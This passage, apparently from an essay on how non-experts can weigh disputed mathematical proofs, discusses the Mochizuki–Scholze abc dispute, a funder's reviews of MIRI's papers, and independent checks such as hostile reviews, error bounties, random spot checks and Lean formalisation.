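Several of Goldman's tests don't help here, because both sides answered each other's arguments and had excellent credentials and records. Scholze won a Fields Medal in 2018, and Mochizuki had proved important theorems in the 1990s. The number of experts on each side does help, if the outsider counts independent sources rather than people. Suppose ten members of the circle accept the proof and one outside team rejects it, with even starting odds and the rates used above. The chance that the proof is valid is above 99.9% if the ten are treated as independent, but 18% if they are treated as one source. Neither figure is a serious estimate, but nearly all the difference comes from one assumption about who influenced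 whom, which an outsider can investigate without knowing any number theory.

The strongest evidence against the proof is that separate readers got stuck at the same corollary, because they had no common teacher in Mochizuki's theory who could have misled them. Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona has since proposed his own way of completing the argument, but both Scholze and Mochizuki reject it. At the end of 2025, most number theorists outside Mochizuki's circle still regarded the conjecture as unproved, and Mochizuki had endorsed formalising his theory in Lean. A regulator who receives a safety proof as disputed as this one should treat it as no proof, and can do so without deciding who is right.

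### How a funder judged theorems

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, was deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, was trying to give the theory of safe AI a mathematical basis. The foundation asked its technical advisers about MIRI's recent papers and commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, all anonymous.

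The reviews were mostly negative. Reviewers mainly complained that the results were minor and the line of research was unlikely to lead anywhere, not that the results were invalid. After talking to its advisers, the foundation compared the total output with what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still gave $500,000, partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the risks of AI early on.

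Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, called the criticisms reasonable overall, but wrote that two of the papers had led directly to a more significant result that MIRI hadn't yet published. The result was *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. He suggested that if reviewers had missed the promise of the earlier papers, it was either because MIRI had explained them badly or because their importance was hard to judge from the papers alone.

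In 2017 the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. One of its main reasons was a very positive review of logical induction by a single machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the foundation considered outstanding. It had not previously found a comparable researcher who was so enthusiastic.

The new review can't simply be counted against the other eight, because it assessed a newer and better result. But a funder who keeps asking will eventually find an enthusiastic reviewer. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of loving mediocre work, the chance that at least one of eight does is 57%. An outsider who hears about one glowing review should ask how many people the funder approached. The advisers weren't neutral either, since four of them had just published a rival research agenda for AI safety. The foundation deserves credit for publishing most of the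 reviews, which let others see how it reached its decision.

The case also shows that an outsider has to tell reviewers exactly what to judge. A theorem can be valid but useless for safety, and a referee asked only about validity would have passed these papers without addressing their usefulness for safety.

### Whether a proof smells right

Experienced mathematicians often form an impression of a proof before checking any of its steps. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* calls this impression the "smell" of the argument. A proof that smells good makes clear which parts are difficult and which are routine, so a misplaced sign is more likely to be fixable.

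In 2008 Aaronson, the computer scientist who lists his own errors, published ten signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong. Some concern presentation, such as not using the standard typesetting software, ignoring earlier work, or drifting into vague wording by the end. Others concern substance, such as a method that would also prove something known to be false, or one that contradicts an established impossibility result the paper never mentions.

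The signs worked because presentation and competence used to go together. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao says that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer, but that "AI has broken that signal". An AI system can typeset a proof perfectly and cite the right papers even when the argument is invalid. It can also produce what Tao calls "odorless" proofs, which are formally correct but give little sense of why they work.

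An outsider can now learn almost nothing from how polished a paper is, though clumsy writing may still be a mild warning. Evidence about the paper's substance is still useful, because it doesn't depend on how the paper is written. For a safety proof, the outsider can ask an expert to run the same argument on a system known to be unsafe, and can understand the result without being an expert. If every step still goes through, the proof is wrong or its conclusion doesn't mean the system is safe.

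An outsider cannot reasonably demand that one person understand everything. Kevin Buzzard told Live Science that in some papers with 20 authors, each author understands only their own part. But an outsider can fairly ask who is responsible for each part and who checked that the parts fit together.

### Checks an outsider can pay for

The existing opinions on a proof may all come from one group of closely connected experts. A reader with funds can pay for an *independent check*, one whose errors don't have the same source as those of earlier checks.

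The simplest method is a hostile review. The outsider hires someone from a neighbouring field, pays them the same fee whatever they conclude, and adds a bonus for a specific, confirmed flaw. The reviewer should also list which steps they derived themselves and which they took on trust. Suppose the extra time and the bonus produce a reviewer who accepts 90% of valid proofs but only 10% of flawed ones. If the proof initially has a 50% chance of being valid, this reviewer's acceptance raises that to 90%, almost as much as acceptance by two ordinary independent experts would. A reviewer might invent objections to earn the bonus, so a third person has to judge the objections.

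An error bounty, a public reward for finding a mistake, reaches people the outsider has never heard of. An unclaimed bounty is good evidence that a proof is correct only if capable people tried to claim it. Suppose the outsider starts out thinking the proof is 50% likely to be correct. If those people had a 50% chance of finding any flaw, the unclaimed bounty raises that probability to 67%. If they had only a 5% chance, it raises it to 51%. A company that advertises an unclaimed bounty should therefore be able to say who looked. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered $1 million for a paper showing a fundamental flaw in Mochizuki's theory. Scholze and Stix believed they had described one five years earlier, so the offer can't settle much until both sides agree on a judge. False reports are a newer problem. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their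 bounty for security bugs in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written submissions.

Random spot checks take little effort but can easily miss an error in a single proof. If one step in 300 is wrong, checking 30 steps at random finds it only 10% of the time. Spot checks work much better on a large collection. If experts checked 60 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, chosen at random, and found no errors, readers could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the manuscripts contain an error that such experts would find. About 36 manuscripts could still contain one. The outsider has to choose the sample after the authors have finished, because authors who knew which pages people would read could take more care with them.

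Formalising the crucial lemma takes more work. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* estimated in March 2026 that formalising a proof typically takes five to ten times as long as writing it, though AI is reducing this. Formalising only the most doubtful step is a good compromise, and Scholze did this with his own work. In December 2020 he asked Lean users to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he still had doubts and suspected that nobody else had gone through the details. Volunteers formalised the hardest part in about six months and the whole theorem by July 2022, and the proof held up.

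The proof's critics should choose which lemma to formalise. In Mochizuki's case they would choose Corollary 3.12, and writing it in Lean would force everyone to state when two copies of an object count as the same. A failed attempt wouldn't show that the corollary is false, since the people formalising it might have misunderstood it. A successful one would still leave open whether the rest of the argument uses the lemma correctly. The security proof of the encryption method OCB2 failed because it misapplied a lemma in this way. Whoever formalises a lemma should therefore also formalise the step that applies it.
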